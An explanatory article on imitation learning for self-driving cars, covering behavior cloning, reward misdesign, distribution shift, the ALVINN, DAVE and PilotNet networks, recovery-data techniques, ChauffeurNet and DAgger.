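# Imitation learning in autonomous driving, from ALVINN to end-to-end systems

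## Learning to drive from recorded human driving

Imitation learning methods train a machine to perform a task by having it reproduce the behavior of someone who can already do it. In autonomous driving, the machine usually imitates a human driver. A car with cameras and other sensors records its surroundings at each moment, along with how the driver steers and uses the pedals. Engineers then adjust a neural network, a mathematical function with thousands to billions of tunable numbers called parameters, until its outputs match the driver's actions. Researchers have built such networks since 1988. Most end-to-end systems, which use trained networks for every step from sensor input to driving, still learn from logs of human driving, as Wang notes in *DriveZero* (2026), which describes a system that does not use human trajectories.

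### Why engineers copy drivers

An alternative to learning from recorded driving is to define good driving explicitly and have a computer search for it. Classical motion planners do this by searching for the path that minimizes a cost function, which an engineer has to write and tune.

Reinforcement learning improves a policy, the function that turns what the car senses into a driving action, by trial and error, usually in a simulator. A reward function scores each step, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the total score over a drive. The method requires no human recordings, but how well the policy learns to drive is limited by how well the reward function measures good driving.

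Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) introduced *CARLA*, an open-source simulator of city driving, with traffic, pedestrians and changing weather, that much later research relies on. They trained one of their first test drivers using a reward with five terms. Speed and progress toward the goal increased the reward, while collision damage, overlap with the sidewalk and overlap with the opposite lane reduced it. The reward had no term for passenger comfort or for red lights, which the cars in those experiments were free to ignore. The opposite-lane term would also penalize a driver for crossing the center line to get around a parked truck.

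Such gaps were common. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, ten of them in detail. For nine of the ten, they could compare a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway to its destination with one in which the car never leaves its parking place. Seven of the nine reward functions give the crash the higher score. For example, if a function adds one point per meter of progress and subtracts 100 for a collision, a crash 500 meters into a one-kilometer trip scores 400, and staying parked scores zero.

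Knox and colleagues also calculated how often a car could crash before each reward function scored driving below staying parked. Even the strictest of the nine scored driving higher for a car that crashes about 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk American 16- or 17-year-old.

These were research prototypes, one of them for a racing game, and there is a reason for lenient penalties. If the penalty for collisions is large enough, a learner that crashes constantly at the start will settle on not moving at all. Knox and colleagues reply that a designer can begin with a small penalty and raise it as the driving improves. The deeper problem is that a full account of good driving would have to combine travel time, the law, wear on the car, the passenger's experience and the interests of everyone nearby into one number. All eight research teams that told Knox and colleagues how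 they had arrived at their rewards had used trial and error. Five years later, *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) still treats hand-written driving rewards as error-prone.

People make these trade-offs every day when driving, even if they could never write them out. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng gave driving as their example of a task whose reward is hard to specify, and proposed inferring the reward from an expert's demonstrations. Behavior cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, copies the expert's actions directly without inferring a reward.

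Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI software at Tesla, made a stronger claim for imitation in a 2025 post, reported in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*. He wrote that by training on human data, "the robots learn values that are aligned with what humans ..." and gave examples of small judgments, such as whether to steer around a puddle or briefly enter an empty oncoming lane. Elluswamy was describing his own company's product, and he equated how people drive with what they value, although recordings also contain speeding and tailgating. Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, expect a policy trained by imitation to perform roughly as well as humans and share their biases, because the training measures only similarity to human driving.

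### The behavior cloning objective

An observation, written o, is everything the policy receives at one moment, such as a camera image and the car's current speed. An action, written a, is what the driver does in response, such as setting a steering angle and an acceleration. Many newer policies instead output a trajectory, a planned path for the next few seconds that a separate controller follows. A demonstration is a stretch of driving by a competent driver, stored as a series of observation-action pairs. The policy is a function F with parameters θ.

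Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*, state the objective for N recorded pairs in one line:

minimize over θ: Σᵢ loss(F(oᵢ; θ), aᵢ), for i = 1, …, N

For each recorded moment, the computer feeds the observation to the network and calculates a penalty, called the loss, from the difference between the network's output and what the driver did. Codevilla and colleagues used the squared difference in steering plus a weighted squared difference in acceleration. Training changes the network's parameters θ in small steps to reduce the total loss. This is supervised learning, the same procedure used to train networks to label photographs, and it requires no driving beyond what was already recorded.

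The training loss also gives every moment the same weight, regardless of what was at stake. Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, trained a small network on about 3.3 hours of driving by the simulator's autopilot. The car was going straight in about 89 percent of the quarter-second windows in that data and braked in only 2 percent, so a network could brake badly and still reach a low average loss.

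A low loss leads to good driving only under two assumptions. The first is that the observation explains the action. Codevilla and colleagues write this as aᵢ = E(oᵢ), where E is a function, so the same view always calls for the same response. This is nearly true on a road without junctions, but it fails at an intersection, where the image does not show which way the driver means to go. Even where the assumption holds, a network can fit the recordings by relying on a cue that accompanies the driver's action without causing it. This is called causal confusion, and *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), an open training recipe from KE:SAI, still lists one form of it among the key challenges.

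The other assumption is that the situations the policy meets on the road resemble the ones in the recordings. A similar assumption usually holds for a network that labels photographs, because a wrong label doesn't affect the next photograph. But a driving policy's actions determine what the cameras show next, so its mistakes can lead to situations unlike those in the recordings.

### Distribution shift

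Suppose a car travels along a straight road at 20 meters per second (72 km/h), and the policy leaves it pointing one degree off the lane's direction. The car then moves sideways at 20 × sin 1°, or about 0.35 meters per second. If the car is 1.8 meters wide and started in the center of a 3.6-meter lane, it has 0.9 meters to spare on each side and reaches the edge of the lane in about 2.6 seconds.

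An attentive driver corrects a drift long before the car reaches the edge of its lane and points outward, so the recordings contain almost no views from that position. Training therefore does little to determine the network's output for such a view. The output may be right by luck or by generalization, or it may steer the car further out, toward views that are even rarer in the recordings. This gap between the situations in the training data and those that arise when the policy drives is called distribution shift.

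In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell derived a bound on how many mistakes a policy can make when one mistake leads to others, which Kieto applies to driving. Let ε be the chance of a mistake at each decision, measured in situations the expert encountered, and let T be the number of decisions in a drive. If mistakes did not affect later decisions, their expected number would be εT. In the worst case, a mistake at step t causes the policy to err at all T − t remaining steps, so the expected total is roughly εT²/2.

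At 20 decisions per second, one minute of driving involves T = 1,200 decisions. With one mistake in 10,000 decisions, the expected number of mistakes in that minute is 0.12 in the harmless case and 72 in the worst case. Over two minutes, the smaller figure doubles and the larger one quadruples.

Actual policies can stay far below this upper bound. Kieto's network drove for hours in CARLA without a collision and sometimes returned to the lane after leaving it, although nobody had recorded such recoveries. This is weak evidence about real traffic because the roads were empty, the policy received lane-center points from the simulator's map, and Kieto reports the runs as personal observations without logged counts. Each recording also began with the car off-center by up to 0.25 meters and three degrees, so the data did contain small corrections. How much a cloned policy drifts evidently depends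 a good deal on what the recordings include.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

Distribution shift also makes a learned driver hard to test. In an open-loop test, engineers run the policy on recorded drives and measure how far its outputs differ from the human's driving, for example by the average distance between the planned and driven paths. Such tests are cheap and exactly repeatable, but the policy's outputs don't affect the recording, so the tests cannot measure accumulating errors, interaction with other road users or the ability to recover, as *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out.

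An open-loop test can miss the steering errors that make a car drift. An output that is one degree off barely affects the score, because the next frame of the recording comes from a car that a human kept in the center of the lane. Even if the same small error recurs in every frame, the average will still look good. Kieto's network came within about 0.013 of the autopilot's steering, on a scale from −1 to 1, but Kieto does not treat this as evidence that the network can drive.

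In a closed-loop test, the policy controls the car, in a simulator or on a road. Each output then affects later observations and the behavior of the surrounding traffic, a point that *Multimodal Action Diffusion for Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) includes in its definition. Engineers count completed routes, collisions and traffic violations. This comes much closer to measuring how well the policy drives, but it requires more resources, and simulator results apply to real driving only to the extent that the simulation resembles the real world.

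### What surrounds the policy

For most of the field's history, the standard design was a modular system, a chain of separate components joined by hand-designed interfaces. In the usual order, as Nebot and Berrio Perez describe it, perception finds the lanes and other road users, prediction estimates where those road users will go, planning chooses a trajectory for the ego vehicle (the car under the system's control), and a controller turns the trajectory into steering, throttle and braking. Engineers can inspect each component and replace it without changing the others. But Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training*, observe that errors accumulate as they pass from one component to the next, and that tuning each component separately does not produce the best overall system.

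An end-to-end system maps sensor data to an action or trajectory with one network, or with a chain of networks trained together. Training adjusts every stage, including the processing of the camera image, to reduce the error in the final output. Many designs fall between modular and end-to-end. The architecture does not determine the training method, since a modular system can contain a planner that imitates people and an end-to-end system can learn from a reward.

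The consequences of a policy's mistakes depend on who has to catch them. *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering body SAE International, defines six levels of automation, from 0 to 5, but for most purposes the most important distinction is whether a human must supervise. With driver assistance, a human must supervise and is responsible, even if the car does all the steering and braking. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, describes the human's role as "You Drive, You Monitor." Tesla's FSD (Supervised) is driver assistance, although it can carry out a whole trip to a chosen destination. SAE assigns these roles by the design of the system, so the human remains the driver even if they stop watching the road.

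In a driverless car, no one on board is responsible for taking over. The robotaxi company Waymo had covered more than 200 million driverless miles by August 2026, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). An error rate that is acceptable when an alert supervisor can correct mistakes may be far too high for a driverless car.

ALVINN appeared in 1988, followed by DAVE in 2004 and NVIDIA's DAVE-2, whose network became known as PilotNet, in 2016. At a robotics conference in 2018, Codevilla and colleagues presented a method for giving route commands to a network trained by imitation. UniAD followed in 2023, and in 2024 Tesla released version 12 of its driving software, its first end-to-end version. The most recent work, from 2025 and 2026, includes NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1, trained on 80,000 hours of selected driving according to KE:SAI, and Wang's DriveZero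 of September 2026, whose planner had no human trajectories to copy.

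## Training a network to steer from camera images

Between 1988 and 2020, engineers built three generations of networks that controlled a vehicle's direction and little else: ALVINN, DAVE, and DAVE-2, later renamed PilotNet. All three are now historical, but they still illustrate behavior cloning well because each maps a camera image to a steering direction with very few hand-designed steps.

### ALVINN on simulated roads

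Dean Pomerleau presented the first version of ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) in a 1988 paper of the same name. The system steered the Navlab, a Chevrolet van that Carnegie Mellon University had converted into a test vehicle.

The network had 1,217 inputs: 960 brightness values from a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels, 256 readings from a laser range finder, and one value for whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image. Every input fed into each of 29 hidden units. A hidden unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a function that keeps it within fixed limits. A bright pixel raises the unit's value if its weight is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative. The hidden units fed in the same way into 45 direction outputs, from a sharp left turn to a sharp right turn, and the van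 took the direction with the highest output. A 46th output passed the road's relative brightness on to the next image. Training had to set about 36,600 weights.

Pomerleau trained this first ALVINN on 1,200 synthetic road images. He labeled each with the curve that would bring the van to the center of the road seven meters ahead, which he calculated from geometry rather than recording a human driver's steering. Training on real images would have required collecting many of them under varied conditions, and collecting them again whenever someone moved the camera. After 40 passes through the synthetic images, the network came within two output units of the correct direction on about 90 percent of new synthetic images. It also steered the real van along a 400-meter path through a wooded part of the campus at half a meter per second.

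Colleagues at the university had driven the same path with similar accuracy at twice that speed, using conventional image processing on a faster computer. But their programs had taken many months to develop and tune, while ALVINN trained in half an hour. That half hour doesn't include writing the program that drew the synthetic roads, which soon became the obstacle. In Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, a network trained on gently curving synthetic roads fails at a sharp real curve. Drawing realistic multi-lane roads would have been too complex to be practical.

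### ALVINN trained by a human driver

In the next version, the network trained on the current camera image while a person drove the van, with the person's steering as the correct answer. The network was much smaller, with 960 inputs from a 30-by-32-pixel image, five hidden units and 30 outputs for steering direction, or about 5,000 weights in total. In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau explains that road tests had shown that five hidden units were enough to steer accurately and that, on a single-lane road, the camera image contained enough information without the laser.

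One preprocessing step was still designed by hand. *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (Pomerleau, 1992), a doctoral thesis, describes a program that reduced each color pixel to a single brightness value by adding its blue level to blue's share of its total light. In shadow, the blue level falls but blue's share rises, because light from the sky is bluish, so the sum stays about the same and most shadows disappear. When Pomerleau gave a network the raw colors instead, it learned a similar weighting, but training took six times as long.

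#### A hill of activation

Pomerleau converted the driver's steering direction into target values for the 30 outputs with this formula:

x_i = exp(−d_i² / 10)

Here x_i is the target for output i, and d_i is its distance from the correct direction, measured in outputs. If the correct direction falls on output 15, the target for that output is 1.00, and the targets fall to 0.90, 0.67, 0.41 and 0.20 on each side, forming a hill centered on the correct direction. If it lies halfway between two outputs, both have a target of 0.98, and the targets fall to 0.80, 0.54, 0.29 and 0.13 on each side.

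The hill gives similar images similar targets, which a small network can fit far more easily. A more obvious scheme would switch on only the correct output. Suppose the road shifts by a few pixels, moving the correct direction from output 15 to output 16. With the hill, no target changes by more than about 0.26. With only one output on, output 15 has to go from fully on to fully off, and output 16 has to do the reverse.

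The hill also lets the network learn more from each example. An image with the correct direction at output 15 provides information about outputs 14 and 16 too, whereas under the on-off scheme the network would learn never to choose a direction missing from the training data. The van could also steer between two outputs, since the program used the center of the hill and not just its highest point.

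Pomerleau also tried a single output whose value stood for the steering direction. This coding also changes smoothly, but it cannot represent two candidates at once, because evidence for a sharp left and evidence for a sharp right cancel out and the network steers straight ahead. Pomerleau trained four networks per coding on 100 images of a single-lane road and tested them on 66 others. The average difference in curvature (one divided by the turning radius) between the network's direction and the driver's was 0.00297 per meter for the hill, 0.00399 for the single correct output and 0.00474 for the single value. The test was open-loop and used few images, but the differences are large, with errors 34 and about 60 percent higher than the hill's.

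#### The buffer

When the network was trained during a drive, a long straight stretch would produce many nearly identical images in a row, and adjusting the weights to fit them would erase what the network had learned about curves. Pomerleau therefore kept a buffer of 200 images, each with its steering direction. In each round, the program took a new camera image, made 14 shifted copies that showed the road as if the van were off-center, and replaced 15 old examples in the buffer with these 15 images.

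In each round, the program removed the ten old examples with the lowest error, so images of straight road that the network already handled well were the first to go. It also removed five others at random. Without this random choice, a moment in which the driver steered badly would stay in the buffer until the network had learned to reproduce the mistake. The program then adjusted the weights once, using all 200 examples, and began the next round. Training took about 50 rounds, or about five minutes with the person driving at 4 mph (6 km/h).

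Pomerleau revised the replacement rule more than once. By the time of the thesis, the program discarded examples so as to keep the average steering direction in the buffer close to straight ahead, on the grounds that left and right turns balance out in the long run. To measure the buffer's effect, Pomerleau trained two networks on a stretch of bicycle path that ended in a long right turn. Both received shifted images, but only one used a buffer. On a different stretch of the path, the network without the buffer drove on average 28.9 centimeters to the right of center, with a standard deviation of 62.7 centimeters. The buffer reduced these figures to 2.7 and 14.8 centimeters.

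#### What the hidden units detected

Because each hidden unit has one weight per pixel, Pomerleau could draw the weights as a picture and see which pattern raised the unit's value. The networks learned these patterns in training, without anyone programming them. When the synthetic roads used to train the 1988 network all had the same width, a typical hidden unit responded to a whole road in one, two or three positions, but when the widths varied, it responded to just one edge of the road. In networks trained live on a two-lane highway, hidden units learned to detect the yellow center line and the white line on the right.

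The network's hidden units developed detectors for anything that correlated with correct steering, whether or not it was useful. Pomerleau trained one network on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch on the right. It drove well in that direction, but in the other direction it swerved from side to side because its hidden units detected the road only weakly and relied heavily on the ditch, which was now on the left.

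#### From the campus to the highway

With live training, ALVINN drove the Navlab van at its top speed of 20 mph (32 km/h), more than twice as fast as any other sensor-based system had driven it. Pomerleau trained separate networks for a dirt road, a bicycle path, a suburban street and a highway. A network trained without snow could not drive in snow, because snow made the road look darker than its surroundings instead of lighter.

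The fastest runs used a second vehicle, the Navlab II. After two miles of training on a highway, a network steered it at up to 55 mph (89 km/h), and its longest run covered 21.2 miles (34 km) at an average of 45 mph. The highway was open to traffic, and 14 cars overtook the vehicle along the way. According to Pomerleau's thesis, the network had help: the vehicle kept to the left lane to avoid confusing exit ramps, and Pomerleau limited its sharpest turn to a radius of 100 meters so that it could not suddenly swerve into another lane. The run ended when the road changed width and the safety driver had to take over.

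To compare the network more closely with a human driver, Pomerleau attached a tube to the vehicle that dripped water along its path, then measured the trail against marks in the center of the road. The network was very small, but on a type of road it had trained on, it steered about as accurately as the person who had trained it. Over 140 meters at 5 mph, its average distance from the center was 6.9 centimeters, compared with 5.7 for the human driver.

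### DAVE, a model truck among obstacles

The DAVE (DARPA Autonomous Vehicle) project applied the method to off-road driving. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded the short project to test whether a network could learn the whole process from sensor input to steering. The vehicle was a radio-controlled model truck, 50 centimeters long, with two cameras. According to Net-Scale Technologies' *Autonomous Off-Road Vehicle Control Using End-to-End Learning* (2004), three to seven people completed the project in seven months, with about $30,000 of hardware. The truck was too small to carry a computer, so it sent its video by radio to a PC, which sent back steering commands.

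*Off-Road Obstacle Avoidance through End-to-End Learning*, by LeCun, Muller and colleagues, describes DAVE's network. Its input was a pair of color images of 149 by 58 pixels, or almost 52,000 numbers. Connecting all of these to 29 hidden units, as in the first ALVINN, would have taken 1.5 million weights. The team instead used a convolutional network, in which a small grid of weights, called a filter, slides across the image and responds to the same local pattern wherever it occurs. A filter of 3 by 3 pixels fits into a 14-by-14 image in 144 positions, which makes 1,296 connections that share nine weights. DAVE's network had six layers, some of filters and some that reduced the resolution, with 3.15 million connections but only about 72,000 parameters. Its two outputs stood for left and right.

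A person wearing video goggles drove the truck through parks, yards and construction sites, going straight until an obstacle came close and then steering around it, always at about the same distance. The team trained the network on 95,000 image pairs from these drives and kept another 32,000 for testing. The network received one pair at a time, because a series of frames would have let it simply continue the driver's current turn.

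LeCun and colleagues sorted every steering angle into left, straight or right, and found that the network and the driver fell into different groups in 35.8 percent of the test frames. Many of these disagreements were harmless. If the driver passed a tree on the left and the network chose the right, every frame of the maneuver counted as an error. Frames also counted as errors when the network began a turn slightly earlier or later than the driver, or when two similar angles fell on opposite sides of a boundary between groups. The error rate is therefore not a collision rate, and LeCun and colleagues inferred from a plot of 8,000 test frames that the truck would have hit very few obstacles.

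In actual driving, however, DAVE averaged about 20 meters between crashes in complex surroundings, according to *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016). At the truck's usual speed of two meters per second, that is one crash every ten seconds. The error rate on recorded frames was a poor guide to driving performance because it counted harmless differences as failures and did not show how soon the truck would crash.

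The share of correct test frames was more useful for comparing networks. It rose from 42 to 64 percent with the same network design when Net-Scale Technologies replaced its early recordings with new ones, made with better radio reception and a more practiced driver, although cleaner test images may account for part of the gain. Giving the network the image from one camera twice, instead of images from both, lowered the share by little more than one percentage point, so the network evidently made little use of the depth information that two cameras provide.

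### DAVE-2 on public roads

Two of DAVE's engineers, Urs Muller and Beat Flepp, joined NVIDIA in 2015 and began applying the same idea to full-size cars. Their network, DAVE-2, had about 250,000 parameters and nine layers: one that normalized the image, five convolutional layers, and three fully connected layers like ALVINN's. When driving, it used a single camera behind the windshield.

By March 2016, Bojarski and colleagues had collected about 72 hours of driving, mostly in central New Jersey, by day and night and in all kinds of weather. For training, they kept only the parts in which the driver stayed in a lane. They took ten frames per second, since a higher rate would have added nearly identical images, and included extra frames from curves so that the network would not be biased toward driving straight. As in ALVINN's training, they added shifted and rotated images.

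The network output a single number, 1/r, where r is the turning radius in meters, negative for left turns and positive for right turns. The radius itself is infinite on a straight road and jumps between large negative and large positive values when the road is nearly straight. A very slight left curve might have a radius of −2,000 meters and a very slight right curve one of +2,000, so two almost identical positions of the steering wheel would be 4,000 meters apart. Their values of 1/r are −0.0005 and +0.0005, with driving straight at zero. Because training minimized the squared error, a network trained on r would have been fitted mostly to differences that hardly matter on the road.

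DAVE-2 represented steering as a single output value, the coding that did worst in Pomerleau's comparison. This probably did less harm in DAVE-2 because its network was far larger and its training data contained only lane keeping, which seldom requires a choice between left and right.

#### What 98 percent autonomy means

Before going onto the road, Bojarski and colleagues tested each network in a simulator built from recorded video. Whenever the simulated car was more than a meter off-center, the simulator counted an intervention and put the car back. They assumed that a real intervention would take six seconds, the time for a person to take control, center the car and switch the system on again, and defined autonomy as the share of time left over:

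autonomy = (1 − (number of interventions × 6 seconds) / elapsed time in seconds) × 100

Ten interventions in 600 seconds take up 60 seconds, which gives 90 percent.

On a typical road test, from NVIDIA's office in Holmdel to Atlantic Highlands, the car steered itself about 98 percent of the time. If each intervention lasted six seconds, a person had to step in about once every five minutes (6 / 0.02 = 300 seconds). Small differences in the percentage can mean large differences in how often a person must step in. At 99 percent, it would be every ten minutes, and at 99.9 percent, every 100 minutes. The figure excludes lane changes and turns from one road to another.

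The car also drove ten miles (16 km) on the Garden State Parkway, a divided highway, without intervention. At highway speed that takes about ten minutes, which is too short to establish how often the network failed. The team later reported that early versions averaged about 10 km between interventions in the center lane of the same highway.

Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers*, examined which parts of the image determined the steering of the network, by then called PilotNet. They traced the strongest responses in its layers back to the pixels that caused them and found lane lines, the lower edges of parked cars and, on a road without markings, the border between pavement and grass. To check this, they shifted only those regions sideways in 200 images. This changed the steering almost as much as shifting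 the whole image did, while shifting only the background had a much smaller effect. Like ALVINN, the network had learned to detect these features with no instruction other than the driver's steering.

### PilotNet in 2020: a path instead of a steering command

By 2020, PilotNet produced a trajectory instead of steering commands. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) explains that the same steering angle leads to different paths depending on the car, the road surface and the sideways slope of the road. A steering angle also doesn't indicate where the car will be a few seconds later, and it is hard to combine with a separate system that detects obstacles. The network learned to produce trajectories from targets of 100 points spaced one meter apart.

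The team also changed the training target. At first, they used the path the human driver had taken, but networks trained on it drove poorly on real roads because they learned to respond to distortions in the shifted training images. The team then had people mark the lane edges in the recordings and used the line midway between them as the target. Human drivers still chose the lane and the maneuver, but PilotNet no longer copied their exact path. In this respect, the 2020 system was closer to the first ALVINN, which had also trained on a calculated road center, than to the later version that learned from a driver.

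Early versions used images of 209 by 65 pixels. At that resolution, the full moon would have been two pixels wide, and a distant exit ramp was barely visible. The predicted path sometimes swerved just before such a ramp. The team also resampled the image to give distant parts of the road more pixels while keeping the resolution of the nearest part the same. This increased the distance between failures in their simulator by about half but required 70 percent more computation.

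With a single front camera and no lidar, radar or map, the best version steered for an average of about 500 kilometers on highways before a human had to take over, roughly 50 times as far as the early versions. On a trip of about 1,300 kilometers from New Jersey to North Carolina and back, partly at night and in heavy rain, the team counted one highway intervention. At 100 km/h, one intervention every 500 kilometers is one every five hours, which would give 99.97 percent under the autonomy formula. The 500-kilometer average covers only divided highways, excluding the places where they split or merge.

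### What remained for the human

None of these networks controlled speed. All but one of ALVINN's outputs represented steering directions, and the other represented the road's brightness. DAVE's team recorded the driver's throttle but trained the network only on steering. NVIDIA's first test car relied on its factory-built adaptive cruise control, which adjusts speed to the vehicle ahead. Even the trajectories of 2020 described where the car should go but not when, because their points were a fixed distance apart.

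The networks also did not choose the route. At a fork, the 1988 ALVINN could swing back and forth between the two branches. Early versions of PilotNet could not start a turn at an intersection, so a person had to take over. The 2020 version produced seven paths: one for staying in the lane, four for the two halves of a lane change to either side, and two for the left and right branches where a road splits. A separate navigation system chose among them. None was a turn at an intersection, although Bojarski and colleagues had designed the network so that they could add more maneuvers. In all of NVIDIA's road tests, a safety driver sat ready to take full control.

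## Teaching the network to recover from its own errors

A network that copies steering needs examples of a car returning to its course after straying, which good drivers seldom provide. The course slides in Interactive Systems Labs' *Lecture ALVINN* outline a way to produce them on purpose. The driver would switch learning off, steer off course, then switch learning back on so that the network trains only on the correction. But this takes a lot of time, depends on the driver to produce a wide enough range of errors, and can be dangerous in traffic.

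### Altered camera images

The easiest alternative is to make the missing images from recorded ones. Pomerleau's program shifted each ALVINN image seven times to the left and seven times to the right, in steps of 0.25 meters, so that the van appeared to be up to 1.75 meters off-center. It moved pixels at the bottom of the image, which show the nearest part of the road, farther than those near the top, as would happen if the camera had moved. It then adjusted the driver's steering direction to account for the shift.

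For DAVE-2, Bojarski and colleagues recorded off-center views with a camera on each side of the central one. For all other positions, and for all rotations, a program transformed the image from the nearest camera. Doing this correctly requires knowing the distance to every point in the scene, which the team did not. The program instead treated everything below the horizon as flat ground and everything above it as infinitely far away. This works well for a level road surface but not for a truck, whose wheels slide sideways in the transformed image while its roof stays in place, so the truck appears to lean. At first the team thought these distortions did little harm, but the distortions later misled PilotNet.

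The team drew the size of each shift and rotation at random, with twice the spread they had measured in human drivers. They labeled each altered image with the steering that would bring the car back to its original position and direction in two seconds. At 20 meters per second, the car covers 40 meters in that time, so closing a one-meter gap requires a curve with a radius of about 800 meters (ignoring the final turn to realign with the road). At half the speed, the radius is about 200 meters.

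The rotations were essential. Before NVIDIA had a car that a computer could steer, the team tested a network on a Husky, a wheeled robot, on a path near their office. They had trained the network on shifted images but not rotated ones. The Husky followed the path for a few tens of meters and then drifted off. Bojarski and colleagues suspected that the network could recover from being off-center but not from pointing in the wrong direction. A drifting vehicle is usually doing both, but a shifted image shows a vehicle that is off-center and still parallel to the path. The team added rotated images, made by moving every pixel sideways by the same amount, with matching steering corrections, and the Husky then stayed on the path.

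Altering images in this way assumes that geometry alone determines the right action. That is reasonable for keeping to an empty lane, but the calculated correction doesn't account for a cyclist beside the car. The altered images also contain no examples of speed errors, such as approaching a stopped car too fast.

### Disturbing the driver

Codevilla and colleagues also recorded with three cameras, but found that the resulting policies were not robust enough. They therefore had a computer disturb the driver's steering by adding a push to one side that built up and then faded. The driver noticed the drift and steered back. They trained the network only on the driver's own steering, so it learned to make the correction.

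Each push lasted long enough to move the car off its line. If the computer had chosen a new random push for every frame, the pushes would mostly have canceled out. Twenty one-unit pushes in random directions typically add up to only about 4.5 units, compared with 20 if they all go the same way. The car would have shaken without drifting, leaving the driver little to correct. Sustained pushes also more closely resemble a policy's errors, which tend to repeat from frame to frame because consecutive camera images are nearly identical.

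The data has a small flaw in that it pairs some images of a drifting car with steering that does not correct the drift, because the driver takes time to react. In an example that Codevilla and colleagues plot, this delay lasts about a second.

Even so, a little of this data made a large difference. Only about 12 minutes of the two hours of simulated driving contained noise. A policy trained with those minutes completed 88 percent of its routes in the CARLA town where the team had recorded the data and 64 percent in a second town, compared with 56 and 22 percent for a policy trained without them. The team also tested a one-fifth-scale truck in a residential area, where a person had to intervene an average of 0.67 times per run when the training data included noise and 8.67 times when it did not. The gap is wide, though each average comes from only three runs.

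Strong noise was exhausting for the driver, even in a simulator. On a public road, pushing a full-size car toward the next lane would endanger other people. The method also produces only the errors that engineers program, which may differ from those the policy will make.

### Synthesized mistakes

In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a network at Waymo on drawings, which avoided the need to distort images or disturb the driver. The network received a top-down picture of an area 80 meters square, with a map showing the lanes, traffic lights and intended route. Other road users appeared on the map as boxes, at positions supplied by a separate perception system. The network output a trajectory for the next two seconds. A program could show the car half a meter further left just by redrawing the picture. However, the network depended on the perception system to detect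 everything that mattered.

The training data amounted to about 60 days of continuous driving, but behavior cloning was not enough. On a narrow street, the simulated car would get stuck behind a parked car or hit it.

A program created mistakes by altering recorded trajectories. It kept the start and end of each trajectory, moved the midpoint by up to half a meter along each axis, and turned the car's heading there by up to 60 degrees. It then fitted a smooth curve through the three points, and the second half of the curve showed the car returning to the driver's path. These examples counted one-tenth as much as real ones in training, so that the network would not learn to swerve.

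Some of the synthetic paths ran into other cars or off the road. Bansal and colleagues kept them, because they had added losses that penalize such outcomes directly. For each future step k, the network outputs a map B_k, which gives the probability that the car will cover each pixel of the picture. The collision loss is:

L_collision = (1 / WH) × Σ B_k(x, y) × Obj_k(x, y), summed over all pixels (x, y)

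W and H are the picture's width and height in pixels. Obj_k is 1 where another road user is at step k and 0 elsewhere, so the loss grows with the overlap between the car and other road users. A second loss penalizes overlap with anything that is not road. Nobody collides in the recorded drives, so a network that imitates them well soon has almost no collision loss left to learn from. The synthetic collisions keep this loss useful throughout training.

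The imitation losses still rewarded the network for following a synthetic path, even one that hit a car. In the final version, the team therefore switched these losses off for a random half of the examples, a technique they called imitation dropout. They compared five versions in simulation, with 20 variations of each situation:

| Training | Hit the parked car | Recovered after starting off-center |
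|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | about half | none |
| With synthetic mistakes | about half | half |
| With synthetic mistakes and added losses | about half | half |
| The same, with imitation losses at half weight | about half | all |
| The same, with imitation dropout | 10 percent | all |

The synthetic mistakes taught the network to recover at lower speeds, but they did not help it get past the parked car. The collision loss did not help with that either, as long as every example also rewarded imitation. The remaining 10 percent is two of 20 variations, and in some of the 20 the car approached too fast to steer around the obstacle in time. Imitation dropout also made the final version worse behind a slow car than the version with half-weight imitation losses. The final version twice tried to pass too aggressively and grazed the edge of the road. All five versions were trained with the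 car's past motion hidden in half of the examples, to keep the network from simply continuing that motion.

Waymo also ran the final version on a real car, where it handled turns and stop signs. Bansal and colleagues judged that the system was not yet fully competitive with conventional motion planning. They expected merging and other highly interactive maneuvers to require exploration in simulation, perhaps with reinforcement learning.

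### Expert labels on the learner's own driving

With shifted images, steering noise and synthetic paths, an engineer has to guess which errors the policy will make. DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, uses the errors it actually makes. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a training loop in which the learner drives, an expert supplies the right action for every situation it reaches, and the learner trains again on all the data collected so far. *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) gives the two steps of round t as:

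π_t = β_t π\* + (1 − β_t) π̂_t

π̂_{t+1} = the policy π that minimizes Σ loss(π(s), π\*(s)), summed over all situations s in D_t

π\* is the expert, π̂_t is the current learner, and π_t is the mixture of the two that drives. D_t contains the situations from every round up to t. The weight β_t is the expert's share of the driving. It can start high, when the learner would still crash quickly, and fall in later rounds.

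The second line looks like behavior cloning, except that the situations come from the learner's own driving. This removes the quadratic growth in errors described earlier, because the error rate is now measured in the situations the policy itself reaches. Training still has to make that rate low, which is harder when the situations include a car halfway off the road.

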